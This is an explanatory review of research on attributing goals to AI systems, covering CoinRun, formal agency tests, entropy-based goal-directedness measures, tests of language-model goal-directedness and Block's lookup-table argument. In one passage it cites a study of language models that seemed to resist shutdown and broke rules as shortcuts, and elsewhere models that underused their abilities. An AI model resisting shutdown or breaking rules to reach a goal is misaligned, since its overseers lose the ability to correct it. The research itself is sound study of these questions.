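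A later experiment shows that an agent's success rate can be misleading about its goal. In *CoinRun* (2023), an agent trained on 100,000 levels with the coin at the right collected it in 59.13% of the test levels. This is weak evidence that the agent was pursuing coins, because a baseline agent managed 55.50%, and the small difference could come from being better at avoiding monsters, lava and dead ends. In one level, the trained agent jumped against the right-hand wall forever with the coin visible behind it. An agent trained by a different method, ACE, went back for the coin in the same situation.

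The theorems explain why no behaviour can strictly rule out that the jumping agent wants the coin. Someone could say that it believes coins exist only at the right-hand wall, or that it can't recognise one anywhere else. But the only reason to assume this is to protect the goal from the evidence, and the assumption would need amending for each new level, whereas "it heads for the end" predicts what the agent does without any amendments.

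Intervention is the most effective of the three replies to the triviality problem, but it works only on goals that somebody has stated beforehand. If the agent had wanted the coin, it should have stopped for one in the middle of the level, and it didn't. The tailored utility function cannot fail in this way, because whoever constructs it waits to see what the agent does and then fits the function to that behaviour. The other two replies, simplicity and a focus on outcomes, help to decide which goals are worth stating. Some formal measures of goal-directedness include a preference for simple goals or a test by intervention.

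Several goals still fit the agent's behaviour when the coin is moved. The agent may be trying to reach the end of the level, to reach a wall, or just to keep going right. An experimenter could distinguish the first goal from the last with a level that starts at the right and ends at the left.

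## Testing whether a goal should be attributed to a system

Almost any behaviour fits some goal, so a useful test must check more than whether a goal fits. Researchers have proposed formal tests of whether a goal describes behaviour better than a set of rules, whether a system would act differently if its actions had different effects, and how much better than chance a goal predicts what the system does.

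### Agent or device

*Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) compares two descriptions of the same system. A "device" description gives the system's response to each input directly, while an "agent" description gives a goal from which the responses follow. This sense of "agent" is narrower than Russell and Norvig's, and it applies primarily to descriptions and only indirectly to systems.

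The informal examples come from Dennett. Someone could say that a falling stone wants to reach the ground, but this wouldn't explain why it follows a parabola, which Newton's laws predict directly. A thermostat is a borderline case, because "if it is too cold, start heating" and "keep the temperature close to the setting" are about equally simple. The last example is the policy network of AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go. The network can play well without searching ahead. A mechanical description of it would consist mostly of a huge list of apparently arbitrary numbers, but "it wants to win at Go" is very short. A purely reactive system can therefore still be a clear case for the agent description.

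To turn this into a calculation, an observer works out how probable the system's actions would be under each description. If A is that probability under the agent description and D is the probability under the device description, and the observer starts with no preference between them, Bayes' rule gives

probability that the system is an agent = A / (A + D).

Real systems make mistakes, so the agent description allows for an error rate ε. The system takes a best action for its goal with probability 1 − ε and some other action otherwise. The observer doesn't know ε, so they average over all values from 0 to 1. The device description likewise averages over all possible responses to each input.

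Suppose the cheese is on the left of the mouse's corridor in five runs and on the right in five, and the mouse goes toward it every time. If getting the cheese is the only candidate goal, the probability of this record under the agent description is 1/11, the average of (1 − ε)¹⁰ over the possible error rates ε. The device description treats the two smells separately, so the probability is 1/6 for the five responses to each smell and 1/36 for all ten. The odds are therefore 36 to 11, about 3.3 to 1, in favour of the agent description, because it uses one error rate for both smells.

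For the mouse that always goes left, the device description again gives 1/36. But going left gets the cheese in only five of the ten runs, so the agent description gives 1/2,772. The odds are 77 to 1 in favour of the device description.

Orseau and colleagues ran a test in a simulated grid, where a triangle moves up, down, left or right among walls and four coloured balloons. Under the device description, the triangle's next move depends only on its last move and the kind of cell in front of it. Four moves and six kinds of cell give 24 situations, so there are 4²⁴, or about 280 trillion, possible deterministic rules. The agent description gives the triangle one of the four balloons as a goal. For this description, the observer also needs a map to work out which moves are best for reaching each balloon.

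Each result is a negative log likelihood, the natural logarithm of the probability with its sign reversed. Lower values are better, and a difference of d between two descriptions means odds of eᵈ to 1 in favor of the one with the lower value.

| What the triangle did | Device | Agent | Odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Went straight to the magenta balloon | 18.16 | 11.31 | about 940 to 1 for agent |
| Took 66 steps to the blue balloon, when 36 would do | 83.53 | 72.04 | nearly 100,000 to 1 for agent |
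| Ran in circles for 25 steps | 18.01 | 37.48 | over 200 million to 1 for device |
| Moved at random for 100 steps | 141.64 | 144.11 | about 12 to 1 for device |

The triangle's wasteful trip to the blue balloon is stronger evidence of a goal than the straight run, because the blue balloon is hard to reach and few rules would get the triangle there.

The odds for the random walk are misleading because the test compares only two descriptions, so one has to score better even when both are poor. An observer who gave each of the four moves a probability of 1/4 would score 100 × ln 4, or 138.6, which is better than both.

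In another run, the triangle headed for one balloon and then turned toward a different one. An agent description with a single fixed goal scored 92.14, much worse than the device description's 64.49. When the goal could change occasionally, the agent description's score improved to 30.30, better than the device description's.

The main weakness of these experiments is that Orseau and colleagues picked the four candidate goals by hand, and the choice of goals can change the result. For the mouse that always goes left, adding "being at the left end" as a second candidate goal with equal weight raises the agent description's probability from 1/2,772 to about 1/22. The odds for the same behavior change from 77 to 1 for the device to about 1.6 to 1 for the agent. The triangle that ran in circles might also have looked like an agent if one of the goals had been to keep circling.

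One proposal for the general case is to consider every computable goal and halve its weight for each extra bit in its description. A goal tailored to a long, irregular path would then need such a long description that it would have too little weight to be chosen. But nobody can carry out this calculation in full, and an experiment with four equally weighted goals doesn't test the idea.

The error rate is also a crude model of mistakes, because it makes all wrong actions equally likely. The smell-following mouse that stopped at a wire fence made the same mistake at every step, and anyone who knew how it worked could have predicted this.

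### Would it have acted differently?

Kenton and colleagues object that this method considers only what a system actually does. If a rock happens to be the right size to block a pipe, its behaviour is optimal for stopping the water, but only by accident, since the rock would not adjust if the pipe were wider. By contrast, a firm that sets its prices to maximise profit would probably change them if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price.

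"Discovering Agents" defines an agent as a system that would adapt its policy if its actions affected the world differently. Its main example is a mouse on ice that chooses between a square to its left and one to its right. The mouse reaches the square it chose with probability 0.75 and slips to the other with probability 0.25. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9. The mouse can't tell where the cheese is on any one run, but it has had many runs to learn these probabilities.

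The mouse ends up on the side it chooses with probability 0.75, and the cheese is on the right with probability 0.9. If the mouse chooses right, it gets the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7. If it chooses left, the probability is 0.3. If an experimenter makes the ice so slippery that the mouse ends up on the wrong side three times in four, these two probabilities swap. A mouse that is after the cheese should then learn to choose left, while a mouse with a fixed habit of choosing right will keep doing so and usually miss the cheese.

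Further experiments can show what the mouse is after. The experimenter could give out the cheese at random, regardless of where the mouse ends up. If the mouse then stops responding to changes in the ice, it cared about its position only as a way to get cheese. The experimenter could also put the mouse on a random side, regardless of its choice. If the mouse still changes its choice when the cheese moves, it isn't making that choice to get the cheese.

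Kenton and colleagues turn these experiments into an algorithm and prove that it correctly identifies every agent, decision and goal in a system, under five assumptions:

- Each agent makes at least one decision that affects something it values, and its decisions and values form a single connected group, separate from those of other agents.
- Agents always choose optimally, given what the others do.
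- They never switch between equally good policies without a reason.
- Apart from agents' decisions, nothing adapts for the sake of its effects.
- The experimenter can change how every part of the system works, and the agents have a chance to learn about each change.

No real mouse meets the second assumption, and few experimenters could meet the last one outside a computer simulation, so the proof is about an ideal experiment. A real mouse that switches sides after the ice changes is still good evidence that it was after the cheese, but a mouse that fails to switch may just be slow to learn.

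In this test, "policy" means the rule that the mouse settles on for a single run. This is narrower than what Russell and Norvig call the agent function, which is the complete mapping from percept histories to actions. A mouse that learns about the new ice and changes sides has adopted a new policy, but its agent function hasn't changed.

### The thermostat and its designer

Suppose somebody replaces a thermostat's heater with a cooler. When the room falls to 18 degrees, the thermostat switches the cooler on and keeps it on as the room gets colder. The thermostat doesn't adapt to the change, so by itself it isn't an agent in Kenton and colleagues' sense. But if its designers had known about the cooler, they would have wired the thermostat the other way round, so the thermostat together with the process that created it does count as an agent.

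"Discovering Agents" counts a system as an agent if it would adapt its policy when its actions affected the world in a different way. For most programs that learn by trial and error, the training process passes this test, because it would have produced a different policy in a different environment. The finished program usually fails it, because its policy is frozen when training ends.

The designer passes the test alone and the thermostat does not, so the two together pass only because of the designer. Kenton and colleagues reasonably conclude that simple systems get much of their goal-directedness from whatever created them. This explains well why a thermostat is wired as it is, but it is less useful to an owner who wants to know what the thermostat will do tonight. The owner can predict that well in cold weather or with a window open by assuming that the thermostat is trying to keep the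 room at 20 degrees. The assumption fails if the heater cools the room instead of warming it, which is the limit the test identifies.

It is also unclear how much of the past to include. The dung beetle doesn't check whether it still has its ball, but if beetles had often lost theirs, natural selection might have produced one that did. By the reasoning about the thermostat, the beetle and its evolution together would be an agent, which is much stranger than calling a beetle one. A thermostat that tried both settings of its switch and kept the one that brought the room closer to 20 degrees would avoid this problem, because it would pass the test without its designer.

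The result also depends on what the experimenter includes in the model. If the experimenter leaves out the cheese, the algorithm will identify the mouse's position as something the mouse values for its own sake. MacDermott and colleagues add that the algorithm needs separate variables for how each part of the system works, such as how slippery the ice is. An experimenter can describe the same mouse with or without those variables, but the algorithm detects an agent only when the description includes them. They also object that the algorithm gives only a yes-or-no result, while goal-directedness seems to come in degrees.

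### Better than chance

"Measuring Goal-Directedness" proposes a measure called maximum entropy goal-directedness. It measures how much better an observer can predict a system's actions by assuming that the system is pursuing a certain goal than by guessing at random.

The observer who assumes a goal must allow for a system that pursues it badly, so for each average utility the system could achieve, the observer takes the most random policy that achieves it. This assumes nothing about the system except its goal and how well it does. In a single decision, these policies give an action with expected utility U a probability proportional to exp(βU), where β represents how reliably the system chooses better actions. If β is 0, all actions are equally likely, and as β grows, the best action becomes almost certain. The observer uses the β that best predicts the system's actions.

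If q is the probability that the observer gave to the action the system took, and n is the number of actions available, then

goal-directedness = the average of ln q − ln(1/n),

added up over all the system's decisions.

The mouse goes toward the cheese 80% of the time, so the best prediction gives "toward" a probability of 0.8 and "away" 0.2. With utilities of +1 and −1, β is ln 2. The average of ln q is 0.8 × ln 0.8 + 0.2 × ln 0.2, which is −0.50. Random guessing gives ln(1/2), which is −0.69. The mouse therefore scores −0.50 − (−0.69) = 0.19. A mouse that always went toward the cheese would score the maximum of 0.69, because it would be perfectly predictable.

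The mouse that always goes left scores 0, because knowing where the cheese is doesn't help predict whether the mouse will get there. A mouse that always goes away from the cheese scores the full 0.69, because MacDermott and colleagues wanted to measure how unlikely it is that a policy's results are an accident, and consistent avoidance isn't an accident either. They note that anyone who wants to distinguish seeking from avoidance can put a minus sign on the score of any system that does worse than chance.

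Doubling every utility or adding a constant to all of them doesn't change the score. The score can grow with the number of decisions. Ten independent runs by the 80% mouse would score 1.9, because they provide ten times as much evidence as one run.

If nobody knows the goal, the observer can try many utility functions and keep the highest score. But if these include utility functions over the system's own actions, every deterministic policy gets the maximum, since each is optimal for some such function. MacDermott and colleagues avoid this by letting the observer leave actions out of the utility functions, for example by allowing only goals about where the mouse ends up. For the same reason, they don't think it would be informative to measure how goal-directed a language model is toward the text it writes.

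### A walk beside a cliff

MacDermott and colleagues tried the measure on CliffWorld, a simulated grid of 4 by 10 squares. A program starts in the top left corner and has to reach the top right without stepping onto a cliff along the top edge, while a wind sometimes blows it one square toward the cliff. The program gains 10 points at the goal square, loses 10 at a cliff square, and loses 1 at every other square.

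The researchers first made the program take some of its actions at random. Its score for the game's actual reward function was 2.4 when a tenth of its actions were random, 0.20 when half were, and almost zero when nine-tenths were.

In a second experiment, the program always played optimally, but the goal area grew from one square to four.

| Size of goal area | Score for the actual reward function | Score for the best function a search found |
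|---|---|---|
| 1 square | 37.8 | 34.3 |
| 2 squares | 21.4 | 32.1 |
| 3 squares | 16.8 | 33.6 |
| 4 squares | 18.9 | 35.4 |

A larger goal area is easier to reach by accident, so reaching it is weaker evidence of a goal. The score for the actual reward function falls as expected, apart from a small rise at the end. The score found by the search doesn't fall in the same way, because the program always heads for the nearest goal squares, and a utility function that rewards only those squares predicts its path better than the reward function it was optimising. A high score therefore doesn't mean that the observer has found the goal the system was given.

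In the first row, the search should have been able to find a function about as good as the actual one, but the one it found scored 34.3 instead of 37.8. Searches of this kind can get stuck, so they give only a lower bound.

The fall from 37.8 for perfect play to 2.4 when a tenth of actions are random seems very steep. A likely reason is that the measure is based on the assumption that serious mistakes are rarer than minor ones, while this program was as likely to make a random move beside the cliff as anywhere else. If so, the measure would also underrate other systems whose mistakes don't depend on how serious the consequences are.

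MacDermott and colleagues also acknowledge that their measure covers only the situations a system usually encounters. Two almost identical policies can therefore get very different scores if they differ in their first move and then spend their time in different places. The CoinRun agent that ran to the end of each level would have scored well for getting coins as long as the coins were at the end. MacDermott and colleagues suggest repeating the measurement after changing the environment, which would combine their approach with that of Kenton and colleagues.

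### Can't or won't

A system can get a low score because it isn't pursuing the goal or because it isn't good at it. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, try to separate the two. They define goal-directedness as the share of its relevant abilities that a system puts to use:

goal-directedness = (actual result − random result) / (best result within its abilities − random result).

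A score of 0 means the system did no better than chance, and 1 means it did as well as its abilities allow, so a weak system can score 1 on a task it does badly.

In one test of goal-directedness, language models work with simulated building blocks, each between 5 and 10 cm tall. A model can measure a block any number of times, but each reading has a typical error of 10%. One task is to build the tallest possible tower from two of the blocks. A tower of two randomly chosen blocks is 15 cm tall on average. Suppose a model measures single blocks accurately enough that it should be able to build towers of 17.2 cm, but its towers average only 16.1 cm. Its goal-directedness is the fraction of the possible improvement over random choice that it achieves, (16.1 − 15) / (17.2 − 15) = 0.5.

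To estimate what a model could do, Everitt and colleagues tested it on each part of the task separately. They asked it only to find the height of one block and recorded its errors. They then simulated 10,000 attempts by a builder who made errors of the same size and always picked the two blocks that seemed tallest.

Another task was to divide blocks of known heights into two towers of nearly equal height, which requires comparing many arrangements. A third also required building the towers, with a 20% chance that any action would go wrong and a 20% chance of a distracting passage from Wikipedia. A fourth combined all of these steps, including measuring the blocks. The researchers ran eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic 30 times on every task and subtask, with three, four and five blocks.

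Most of the models didn't make full use of their abilities. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest, and the results couldn't rule out full use on the tasks that involved measuring. The clearest difference was that every model took fewer readings of each block when measuring was part of a larger task than when it was the whole task. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote that it should probably measure each block several times, but it took only one reading of each, when four would have halved the typical error. One of those readings was 11.32 cm, more than the height of any possible block.

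The measure also separated the models' ability from how much they used it, as it should. GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o were nearly perfect at building a given pair of towers, but did no better than the other models when they also had to choose the towers. They therefore scored lower on goal-directedness than models that were worse at building.

Everitt and colleagues considered whether the models were just bad at handling long conversations. When the researchers led the Gemini models through all the parts of a task in one conversation, the models usually did better than when they had to organise the task themselves. On the two-block tower, Gemini 2.0 Flash did better when told to "really go for it" and worse when told that its answer didn't matter, but even with encouragement it fell well short of its abilities.

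The models ranked in roughly the same order on all four tasks. The ranking was also similar on a quite different test of persistence, in which a tall tower collapsed and the model could rebuild it or give up. This is some evidence that the score reflects a lasting property of each model, although all the tasks involved blocks. The models were from early 2025 or earlier, so the results are weak evidence about current ones.

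Everitt and colleagues call what they measure "willingness", which may be too strong a word. A model that measures a block ten times when asked for its height may not see that a good tower needs the same care, which would be a failure of planning rather than willingness. Everitt and colleagues checked the models' written reasoning and found that it nearly always had the right approach, but on three of the tasks some models needed a hint that their first arrangement might not be the best one. The score also covers only the goal in the prompt. Developers may have trained a model to give short answers, and taking few measurements could serve that goal very well.

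*Instrumental Choices* also distinguishes what models can do from what they tend to choose, though it studies models breaking rules as a shortcut.

*Instrumental Choices* (2026) reviews earlier studies in which models seemed to resist being shut down, and reports that ambiguous instructions and sensitivity to wording explain much of that behaviour. Behaviour that depends so heavily on the prompt is poor evidence of a goal.

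### The useless key

A second goal, or something like one, can interfere with the goal in the prompt. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) had OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B navigate simulated grids to a goal square. When a locked door blocked the route, the model fetched the key and reached the goal in all 100 runs. When they removed the door, making the key useless, the model still picked it up in 17% of runs, and 75% of its wasted moves were toward the key. They suggest that the model had learned to associate keys with progress in games.

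Arghal and colleagues also asked whether the model's mistakes made sense given how it represented the grid. They trained a separate program to reconstruct a map of the grid from the model's internal activity, and found that on average 57.9% of the model's wrong moves would have been right on the reconstructed map. So a system's failure to reach a goal doesn't necessarily mean it lacks that goal.

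The figure is suggestive but not strong evidence. Two of the four moves are often equally good on an open grid, so even a badly wrong map would make many mistakes look optimal by chance. The real grid also predicted the model's moves better than the reconstructed one did, with about 87% optimal on the real grid and 82.5% on the reconstruction.

### No cheese, a stone, a black hole and two mice

Rajcic and Søgaard doubt that any of this can be an objective measurement. They aim most of their counterexamples at MacDermott and colleagues' measure.

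In Rajcic and Søgaard's maze without cheese, a mouse that wanders at random scores 0 for goal-directedness toward cheese, though it might seem perfectly goal-directed. No policy gets more cheese than any other, so assuming that the mouse wants cheese predicts its behaviour no better than random guessing. Rajcic and Søgaard acknowledge this but reply that 0 is also the highest score available in that maze, which makes every behaviour equally goal-directed. The best answer is that a score of 0 means there is no evidence, just as identical marks on an exam with no questions wouldn't show that every student knows the subject. The drawback is that a hungry mouse that searches every corner of the empty maze also scores 0, so an experimenter has to put some cheese back to find out what it wants.

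A stone in place of the mouse can't move, so its behaviour is both random and optimal. Rajcic and Søgaard accept that the measure may already deal with this case. Because the stone can do only one thing, it scores ln 1, which is 0. They also think Everitt and colleagues' approach could help, because it takes a system's abilities into account. For the stone, however, the best result within its abilities equals the random result, so the formula divides 0 by 0 and gives no answer. That is arguably the right outcome, since the stone's behaviour could never have shown a goal.

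A harder case is the black hole that swallows the mouse whichever way it turns. MacDermott and colleagues prove that a system scores 0 for any goal it can't affect, and the proof requires only that every policy has the same expected utility. Rajcic and Søgaard find it unclear whether the proof applies if the mouse's moves are modelled as leading to different but equally valuable states. It does, because every policy still has the same expected utility. The score changes only if one route is valued more than the other, perhaps because it is quicker, and that would be a different goal.

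In the last example, two mice are looking for the same cheese. Each can smell it and see what the other decides, and they decide at the same time. Each decision depends on the other, so a diagram of what influences what contains a loop, which the standard calculations don't allow. Methods from game theory can handle some of these cases, but the computation required grows exponentially with the number of possible decisions.

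We can remove the loop by keeping track of time, since each mouse can respond only to what the other has already done. To measure one mouse, an experimenter can treat the other as part of its environment and use the single-mouse method. The score will hold only for that rival. A mouse that sees its rival walk away from the cheese has to judge whether the rival is bluffing or has a poor sense of smell, and it might act differently with another rival.

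Kenton and colleagues' test also allows each agent's policy to depend on the other's. One of their examples is a learning program in which one part chooses actions and another advises it by predicting rewards. The test correctly identifies these parts as two agents with different goals, so it should also be able to separate two mice that compete for the cheese. It would fail to separate them if they cooperated, because it counts agents that share a goal as one agent. Kenton and colleagues found this limitation in an example with a human and a robot.

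None of these replies makes the calculations easy, and MacDermott and colleagues concede that their measure may be impractical in large environments, but a quantity can be objective even if it is hard to calculate.

Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that a score describes only how well a formal model fits a system, not a property of the system. The score does depend on the model, since the mouse that always goes left scores 0 for getting cheese and 0.69 for being at the left end. But these results don't conflict, and anyone who makes the same measurements will get the same two numbers. MacDermott and colleagues describe a score as the evidence that a chosen set of variables provides, and warn that a low score may mean only that nobody measured the right thing. Rajcic and Søgaard don't consider such measures fundamentally misguided, provided that people use them in suitable settings and state their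 assumptions. The remaining disagreement is mostly about whether to call a result objective when it depends on a stated choice.

Some researchers would prefer to put AI systems in realistic simulations with other agents and watch for signs such as persistence, without first defining a goal. This could reveal behaviour that nobody had thought to test for. But to judge whether a system is persistent, an observer still has to decide what it is persisting in.

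## Whether a goal must be represented inside the system

Two hypothetical automated taxis would make the same turn at every junction, whatever their passengers asked for and whatever happened on the road. One stores the passenger's destination and works out each turn from a map. The other has no map or stored destination and looks up each turn in an enormous table. If a passenger asks each taxi to go to the station, do both taxis have the goal of getting there?

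On the **behavioural view**, a goal is a pattern in what a system does and would do. The taxis have the same policy, so if one has the goal, the other has it too. On the **structural view**, a goal is an internal state that helps select the system's actions. Only the taxi that stores a destination has such a state.

On the structural view, even a simple device could have a goal. The setting on a thermostat's dial helps determine when the heater comes on, and turning it from 20 to 17 predictably changes what the thermostat does. By contrast, nothing in the program of Russell and Norvig's simple vacuum cleaner stands for a clean floor. The thermostat could therefore have a goal on this view while the vacuum has none, although both reliably produce a certain result.

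To test the two views against each other, we need systems that would behave identically in every situation. The three mice on the open floor don't work because they behaved differently once there was a fence, so we can distinguish among them on either view.

### Aunt Bertha sells a car

The philosopher Ned Block (1981), in *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, describes a machine that holds a typed conversation for an hour. Its programmers first list every possible typed conversation of up to an hour in which one side always replies sensibly. They might keep these replies consistent by writing what Block's Aunt Bertha would say. When a judge types a sentence, the machine finds the listed conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and types its next sentence. After the judge replies, the machine looks for conversations that begin with all three sentences and repeats the process.

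Block concludes that the machine "has the intelligence of a toaster". If it makes a clever pun, one of the programmers thought of it. He infers that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on how a system produces it. He accepts that Martians with mechanisms quite different from ours could be intelligent, and claims only that some mechanisms, such as this machine's, rule intelligence out.

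Block uses the machine to discuss intelligence, but we can adapt it to goals. Suppose the programmers imagine that Aunt Bertha is trying to sell her car. If the judge objects to the price, the machine offers a discount. If the judge talks about the weather, it mentions how well the car starts in the cold. It persists, tries different approaches and adjusts to what the judge says, so on the behavioural view it has the goal of selling the car. On the structural view, that goal belonged to the imagined aunt and guided the programmers, but no state of the machine represents it.

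Block compares his machine to a man called Jones, who plays chess against two grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves against the other. On either board, Jones seems to be a brilliant player trying to win, but a win on one board means a loss on the other. The goal of winning that guides his moves belongs to the grandmasters he copies.

A defender of the behavioural view can reply that Jones's behaviour would reveal that he is copying, because he would have no moves to copy if one grandmaster went home. Block's machine is a harder case because its programmers can't hear the judge, and it would behave the same way if they were all dead.

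### The judge's sixth remark

The programmers prepared the machine for every remark that could be made within the hour, so it would keep trying to sell the car whatever was said. Asking how it would have answered a different remark therefore doesn't help.

The machine's behaviour does change when the hour ends, because it runs out of prepared replies, whereas the aunt could continue. Block answers that the programmers could have prepared for a longer conversation, and that people have limits too, since few could keep up a conversation for ninety years. A critic might say that the aunt's way of understanding language would let her go on indefinitely if she had enough memory, while the machine's would not. Block accepts this because it is a claim about what is inside the aunt and the machine.

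The list of conversations would also be impossibly long. Block assumes there are about 10¹⁵ meaningful sentences of 20 words and that an hour's conversation contains 100 of them, which gives 10¹⁵⁰⁰ possible conversations. He also describes a smaller version, a branching tree with only one reply to each thing the judge might say. If the judge makes 50 remarks, the tree still needs about 10⁷⁵⁰ branches. A machine with one entry for every atom in the observable universe could cover only the judge's first five remarks.

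Block replies that his machine only has to be logically possible, because he is attacking a claim about what intelligence is. That is fair, and it works equally well against the claim that having a goal consists in behaving in a certain way. But the size of the lookup table matters to anyone studying a real system, because a real table has gaps that a judge can look for by making unusual remarks. If a system responds sensibly to fifty remarks that nobody could have prepared for, it almost certainly isn't relying on a complete table. Behaviour in new circumstances is therefore good evidence about structure, although it doesn't show that the structure includes a separate state for the goal.

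### A table that nobody wrote

Much of the intuition against Block's machine comes from the fact that programmers thought of all its replies. McDermott (2013), in *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test*, describes a way to produce such a table without them. He imagines that cognitive scientists eventually write a program that accurately models a human mind. Software can already rewrite a program into a faster one with the same outputs, and McDermott argues that enough rewriting could turn the model into a table. The table could also store a delay for each reply to preserve the model's timing, since a person takes longer to divide 40,803 by 203 than to add 347 and 702.

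McDermott concludes that we should grant the table whatever mental states we would grant the original program. We can make the same argument about the taxi. If the taxi saves the route to the station to avoid working it out again, it doesn't seem to lose its goal. Its engineers could keep saving routes, one junction at a time, until the taxi never used its map, and the goal wouldn't obviously disappear at any point.

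The argument makes it harder to dismiss the table, but a series of small changes can still add up to a large one. If an engineer changes the first taxi's stored destination from the station to the airport while it is driving, all its later turns will change to match. To redirect the table-driven taxi without a new request from the passenger, the engineer would have to rewrite a vast number of entries. Two taxis with the same policy can therefore differ in ways that matter to an engineer, because a policy doesn't specify what a system would do if somebody edited its program, damaged it or trained it further.

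### Anger and rockets

The AI safety researchers Adam Shimi and Richard Ngo debated the same question online. Shimi argued that people ask whether an AI system is goal-directed mainly to find out whether it will be safe and useful, which depends on its behaviour. So he thought two systems that would behave identically in every environment should count as equally goal-directed, even if one is a lookup table. Although he wanted the definition to mention only behaviour, he thought researchers would still have to examine a system's program to work out how goal-directed it is, because nobody can observe its complete behaviour.

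Ngo compared goal-directedness to anger. We want to know whether someone is angry, partly because it helps us predict what they will do, but anger is most naturally described as an internal state. An angry man may imagine punching someone and never do it, and a calm man may pretend to be angry. Shimi replied that if a man would act the same way in every situation whether he was angry or pretending, knowing which was true couldn't help anyone predict what he would do.

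Ngo thought this case was too remote from experience to guide our concepts. An engineer building a rocket needs to know that the engine is longer than a door handle, but not what happens to lengths near the speed of light. Likewise, we will never meet two generally intelligent systems that behave exactly alike but think in very different ways. But we do meet systems that behave alike in the cases we have seen. For example, the full version of AlphaGo searches ahead, while one of its networks playing alone does not. Someone who only watched their games might struggle to tell them apart, but knowing which one searches ahead helps to predict their moves in new positions.

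Another participant objected that Shimi's purpose didn't justify his definition. Goal-directedness may be an internal cause of behaviour even if we care about it only because of the behaviour it causes. Doctors care about influenza because of what it does to patients, but they define it by the virus. Shimi accepted that his original argument probably failed, though he still wanted to treat systems with identical behaviour alike.

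In a later post, Shimi called his earlier writing on the subject confused. He now claimed that researchers need to better understand the range of behaviour that goal-directed systems show. He pointed out that even a structural definition would have to pick out structures that lead to such behaviour. He denied wanting to do without beliefs and desires or to ignore what is inside a system. This position is much easier to accept. Ngo could still dispute whether anyone can describe that range of behaviour without first describing how the systems think, but little else.

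The post *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Goal-Directedness* proposes separate names for two kinds of goal-directedness. A system is behaviourally goal-directed if we can predict what it does by attributing goals to it. It is mechanistically goal-directed if we can divide its internal workings into a fairly compact goal and a process that pursues it, and if that process could achieve the goal in many environments.

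The post's analogy comes from the theory of computation. A simple machine reads a string of 0s and 1s and checks whether the tenth symbol from the end is a 1. A design that may guess when it has reached that symbol needs 11 states, while one that never guesses needs 2¹⁰ = 1,024, because it must keep track of the last ten symbols. Both accept the same strings. Judged by its behaviour, the larger machine is best described as a guesser, because that description is much shorter, even though no guessing happens inside it.

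The post conjectures that, under certain assumptions, a system that is behaviourally goal-directed will also be mechanistically goal-directed. The assumptions might be that its goals are complicated enough and its environments varied enough. Block's machine would be a counterexample without such assumptions. The conjecture is plausible with them because a system with limited storage can't hold a separate response for everything that might happen, which is also why Block's machine can't be built. But the system could still rely on a large collection of rules of thumb, and the post leaves open how much goal-directed behaviour these could produce.

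### A counter that stands for a belief

Biehl and Virgo (2022), in *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs*, take a position between the two views. (A POMDP, or partially observable Markov decision process, is a standard model of decisions in which some facts are hidden.) They assume that we know exactly how a system's internal states change, and ask whether we can consistently interpret those states as beliefs and the system's actions as the best ones for some goal, given those beliefs.

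Suppose a robot mouse has to keep pointing toward some cheese, which is either to its left or to its right. Its nose reports "left" or "right" and is sometimes wrong. A counter starts at 0, goes up by 1 for each "left" and down by 1 for each "right". The robot points right if the counter is negative and left otherwise.

| Reports so far | Counter | Chance that the cheese is on the left, if the nose is right 3 times in 4 | The same chance, if the nose is right 9 times in 10 | Points |
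|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 | left |
| Left | 1 | 3/4 | 9/10 | left |
| Left, left | 2 | 9/10 | 81/82 | left |
| Left, left, right | 1 | 3/4 | 9/10 | left |
| Right | −1 | 1/4 | 1/10 | right |

The third column's interpretation of the counter is consistent. Under it, every report changes the robot's belief exactly as Bayes' rule requires, and pointing toward the side the robot believes is likelier gives it the best chance of pointing at the cheese.

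Not every internal mechanism can be interpreted this way. If the counter moved up or down at random regardless of the nose's reading, the same reading could take the robot from one belief to either of two others, but Bayes' rule permits only one.

An interpretation can fit even if the beliefs it attributes to the robot are false, however. If somebody takes away the cheese, the robot's beliefs are wrong but still change consistently. Several interpretations can also fit the same robot, as the fourth column shows. We could say that the robot wants to point away from the cheese and treats a report of "left" as evidence that the cheese is on the right. It would then do exactly the same things for a different goal. Full knowledge of the mechanism narrows the possible interpretations but doesn't always settle whether a system seeks something or avoids it.

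In Biehl and Virgo's account, only beliefs have to correspond to internal states. The goal is a reward function that belongs to the interpretation, and the system never observes the rewards. Their definition therefore doesn't exclude Block's machine just because it uses a table. In the tree version, the machine's place in the tree records the whole conversation, so we can interpret each place as the beliefs a perfect reasoner would have after that conversation. The machine would then qualify if its replies were the best for some goal.

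Real animals and most real programs would have more trouble meeting the definition, because it requires perfect reasoning and optimal action. Biehl and Virgo chose these requirements to make the definition precise, and don't claim that they are realistic.

*A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency* proposes a structural condition for agency. The way a system transforms its inputs must change as a result of the system's past activity. Block's machine would fail this condition because a fixed table with a record of the conversation has memory, but its rule for using that memory never changes. Whether a learning program meets the condition depends on how we describe it. We can describe the program as a fixed rule for updating some stored numbers, and its rule then changes only if we count those numbers as part of the rule rather than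 as part of its memory.

### A thousand small networks

We can't learn what real systems contain from definitions alone, so some researchers have tried to detect goals in neural networks directly. Xu and Rivera (2024) made an early attempt in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*. They generated 10,000 small simulated worlds, each with ten states and four actions. In half of them they computed a policy that pursued a reward, and in the other half they chose a policy at random. They then trained a classifier to distinguish the two kinds of policy. The most useful clue was whether a policy stayed put in some state, because reward-pursuing policies did this less often.

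They also tested Llama-2-7B, a language model from Meta. They trained some copies to predict every token (a word or part of a word) in a set of maths texts. They scored other copies on only one random token per text, to imitate a rare reward, which requires planning ahead. A classifier that read the copies' internal activity could also rank copies trained on different maths texts. It rated those scored on one token as the most goal-directed, then those scored on ten, then those scored on all.

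The classifier's results are weak evidence about goals. A model scored on one random token doesn't have to look further ahead than a model scored on every token, since it still only has to predict what comes next. The classifier may have learned to recognise traces of a training method, and it couldn't identify any model's goal.

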